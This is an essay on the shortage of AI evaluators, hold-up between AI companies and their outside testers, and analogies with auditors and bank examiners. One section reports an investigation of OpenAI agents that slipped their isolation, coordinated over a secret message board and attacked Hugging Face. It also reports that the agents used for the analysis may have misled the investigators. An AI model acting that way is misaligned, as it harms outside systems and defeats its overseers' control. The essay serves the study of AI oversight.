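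The British allowance seems to have helped recruitment, but the institute also had far more money than CAISI, so it is hard to say how much the allowance alone helped.

A pay limit protects a government from hold-up over salaries, because an official who demands more can't get it. But it also prevents deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a tester's work is worth $1 million a year to an institute, and a company offers her $600,000. Any salary between those figures would leave both better off than if she left. If the institute can't pay more than $200,000, she probably leaves, and $400,000 of value is lost every year. Those who stay care a lot about public service, have already made their money, or haven't had a good offer yet.

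Governments can also borrow people. American agencies can take staff from universities and eligible nonprofits for two years, extendable to four, but this scheme doesn't cover staff from AI companies. The EU takes national experts whose home employers keep paying them. Such loans get round the pay limit, but borrowed staff leave regularly and take their experience with them, as happens with rotation. Loans from evaluation groups to institutes also don't increase the total number of testers.

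US conflict-of-interest law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a former Anthropic employee who joins the government would normally have to sell her shares before testing Claude. Selling them is easier now that they trade publicly.

These institutes are taking on more work. In May 2026, CAISI's parent department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework for overseeing the most capable models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the framework's reviews would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry them out.

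That condition would give companies an incentive to hire away CAISI's best testers, because each hire would bring them a good employee and leave them facing a weaker examiner. If every release had to wait for a review instead, the same hire would lengthen the queue for the company's own next model, so companies would want CAISI to be well staffed. But a shortage of officials could then delay safe releases.

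### Access that a company can withhold

Evaluators also depend on the companies for access to models, logs, and people who can explain both. Learning how one company's systems work is a specific investment that loses much of its value if the company ends the evaluator's access.

Some overseers have legal powers. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the office can't investigate an incident it doesn't know about. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and has not said whether it told the office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents must be reported.

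Private evaluators have no such powers. METR, a nonprofit, grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center that examined GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the team's warning that it could not reliably judge the model's risks without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (extra training). METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and called for formal commitments on access. A company that has made no such commitment can refuse the next test without breaking a promise.

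### What OpenAI let METR see

The clearest example of such terms is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had recently proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

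The agreement left out other questions that METR had proposed, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. METR could therefore say a lot about what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

The investigators were originally meant to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a broader search for agents that had used the main secret message board.

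The extra time changed the results. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to the one that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after two days, METR could have published that mistake with no way to discover it.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They could ask for more data, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

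The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that they had deliberately misled it. METR therefore depended on OpenAI for both the evidence and the model used to analyze it. OpenAI was generous with access to the model, raising the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute.

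METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It could have afforded to buy those credits, since it had raised roughly $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, but it had no way to buy the transcripts.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR had given the company a private version with more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. To protect itself, METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had not removed anything important without an explanation in the text.

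The published report was unflattering to OpenAI. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

### Hold-up without a threat

METR acknowledged in a footnote that its investigators knew a report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls as they drafted, edited and agreed redactions. The investigators stood by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI apparently never threatened METR, which praised the company's openness.

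Suppose an evaluator hopes to carry out ten more investigations, and including one blunt sentence in a report would make each of them 5% less likely to happen. Including it would then mean losing half an investigation on average. Leaving it out may be sensible if it adds little to the report. But the evaluator will face the same choice in the next report, and readers can't tell what was left out.

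This is a mild form of hold-up, because the company controls something the evaluator needs and has already invested in learning to use. Working for several companies doesn't solve the problem, because they can all see how the evaluator treated the last one. A large donation doesn't solve it either. The evaluator also depends on employees to explain the data, and they may have become more cautious after OpenAI dismissed the employee who was METR's technical contact in October.

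OpenAI also depended on METR, because after the attack it needed someone the public would believe. If METR had walked out and explained why, the company would have looked worse than if it had never invited anyone. But METR's leverage depends on how many other groups would be equally credible. As with backups inside a company, training more evaluators weakens each one's position as long as the company chooses among them. If a regulator chose instead, the company couldn't use a larger pool to get better terms.

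### Auditors and bank examiners

Older kinds of oversight divide up access, payment and publication differently.

| Overseer | Who can end the access | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors, plus free credits from OpenAI | A long report, after redactions |
| Auditor of a listed company | The company, but it must find another auditor | The company | A short opinion on the accounts |
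| Resident bank examiner | The regulator | The regulator, often out of fees from banks | Very little |

The auditor of a listed company has some protection because the company must have an audit. That wasn't enough at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for services other than auditing. Congress then banned auditors from selling many of those services to companies they audit, made the board's audit committee responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a public body to inspect auditors' work. Besides the five-year limit for lead partners, EU law generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions.

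Changing who picks and pays auditors may do more than rotating them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested such a change in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. A smoke reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement that a model is safe.

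A shortage of auditors may make governments reluctant to punish them. Only four global audit firms remained after Andersen collapsed. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial, and many people thought the fear of being left with three was a reason. A government that relied on two or three AI evaluators might be just as reluctant to disqualify one for bad work.

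Resident bank examiners work inside the largest banks for years at a time. The bank can't send them away, but they may come to see things as the bank does. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings in which some of her colleagues seemed reluctant to press the bank. The New York Fed fired her in 2012 after seven months. She said it fired her because she had refused to change a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

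Broader evidence is less damning. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often, but the study found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. It pointed instead to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources.

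Examiners can also find problems but fail to get them fixed. Better access would not have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had.

One of the main American bank regulators normally moves the lead examiners of large banks every five years to limit the risk of capture. AI evaluators could also rotate without losing much experience, but new postings would be harder to find, because there are few frontier companies and a company may not welcome an evaluator who knows its rival's secrets.

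### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, on the model of bank supervisors. He committed Anthropic to giving such a team ongoing, employee-like access so that it could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

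*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). So Anthropic can't stop a critical report, but how much evidence the report contains will depend on what the company treats as sensitive. A statement like the one at the top of METR's OpenAI report would help readers judge this.

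Continuing access should reduce the hold-up problem in one way. At OpenAI, the investigators needed a new invitation for each return visit. A team already in the building can follow up an odd result the next morning, and the company would have to expel the team openly to stop that work.

Anthropic can expel METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is the strongest, and it is the main difference between METR and a bank examiner. A law or a long contract with a penalty for early termination could fix this.

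The complaint that evaluators are too close to the companies is harder to deal with. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Applying that standard to AI evaluators would make their findings more believable, but in such a small field it could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work, shrinking the pool as security clearances do.

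A more familiar conflict of interest is financial. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on these fees, but it also helps its clients use Claude under a partnership announced in December 2025, so its business would suffer if its evaluators found that Claude was unsafe. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron raised a similar question about whether it could audit the company impartially.

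Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough for 800 evaluators if each cost $500,000 a year. If the EU's rules cover 5 to 15 companies and each took in a team of six, they would need 30 to 90 evaluators. A shortage on that scale would be due to a lack of skilled people rather than a lack of money.

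Accenture would enlarge the pool if it retrained some of its many engineers and consultants, but not if it hired METR's staff. Faculty, its specialist AI business, will lead the work and had already worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, so at least some of the people aren't new to the field.

Access can produce new evaluators, because people learn this work by doing it. If each team of six included two trainees, 15 companies would be training 30 people at a time. But the companies could then hire them, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to offend it. American audit law discourages such moves by making an audit firm wait a year before auditing a company whose new chief executive or finance chief came from the audit team. A similar rule for AI evaluators would protect their independence, though it might also deter some people from taking the job.

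### More posts and the same few people

Most of the new rules create posts faster than anyone can train people to fill them. The clearest case is the White House accord, in which the six companies made their pledges about safety teams and auditors. President Trump and the companies signed it in September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

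The accord had no dates until 3 December, which left the companies 28 days to meet the first deadline, on 31 December. Stan reports that they must also announce a plan for technical safety controls by then. Nobody can learn to test a frontier model that quickly. A company can meet the deadline by giving existing staff a new title, recruiting from a rival or an evaluation group, or hiring a large audit firm, but none of these increases the total number of experienced model testers by the deadline.

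The January deadline may do more to widen the pool, because it concerns minimum standards for internal controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep models from getting into other systems "in unexpected ways". Ordinary IT auditors could check the limits on access, leaving the scarce specialists to judge alignment. If the companies ask the same specialists to do both, the standards will make the shortage worse.

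In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the law should require embedded evaluators. This is one of his five principles for legislation, which also cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on the speed of development. The biggest weakness of the present arrangement is that a company can send its evaluators away. A law would prevent that, but it would also make every frontier developer look for a team of evaluators at about the same time.

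Anthropic's earlier proposals deal more directly with the supply of evaluators. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. Companies would have six months to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic also proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them. This is close to what worked in Gujarat, and it would let the pool grow without giving companies more bargaining power. But one tester might need about six months just to learn one company's systems, so phasing in the requirement over a longer period, starting with the largest developers, would put less strain on the supply.

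The EU's Code of Practice spreads responsibility more widely within each company by requiring signatories to assign risk roles at every level, from the board to the operational teams. Managers, directors and ordinary auditors can fill most of these roles, so the Code draws on people who aren't already testing models, though they will still rely on the testers for information.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test many models before release, but a company may go ahead without them if it looks early enough and still can't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception keeps a handful of evaluators from holding up a release, and it also means a company loses little if the evaluators are all busy.
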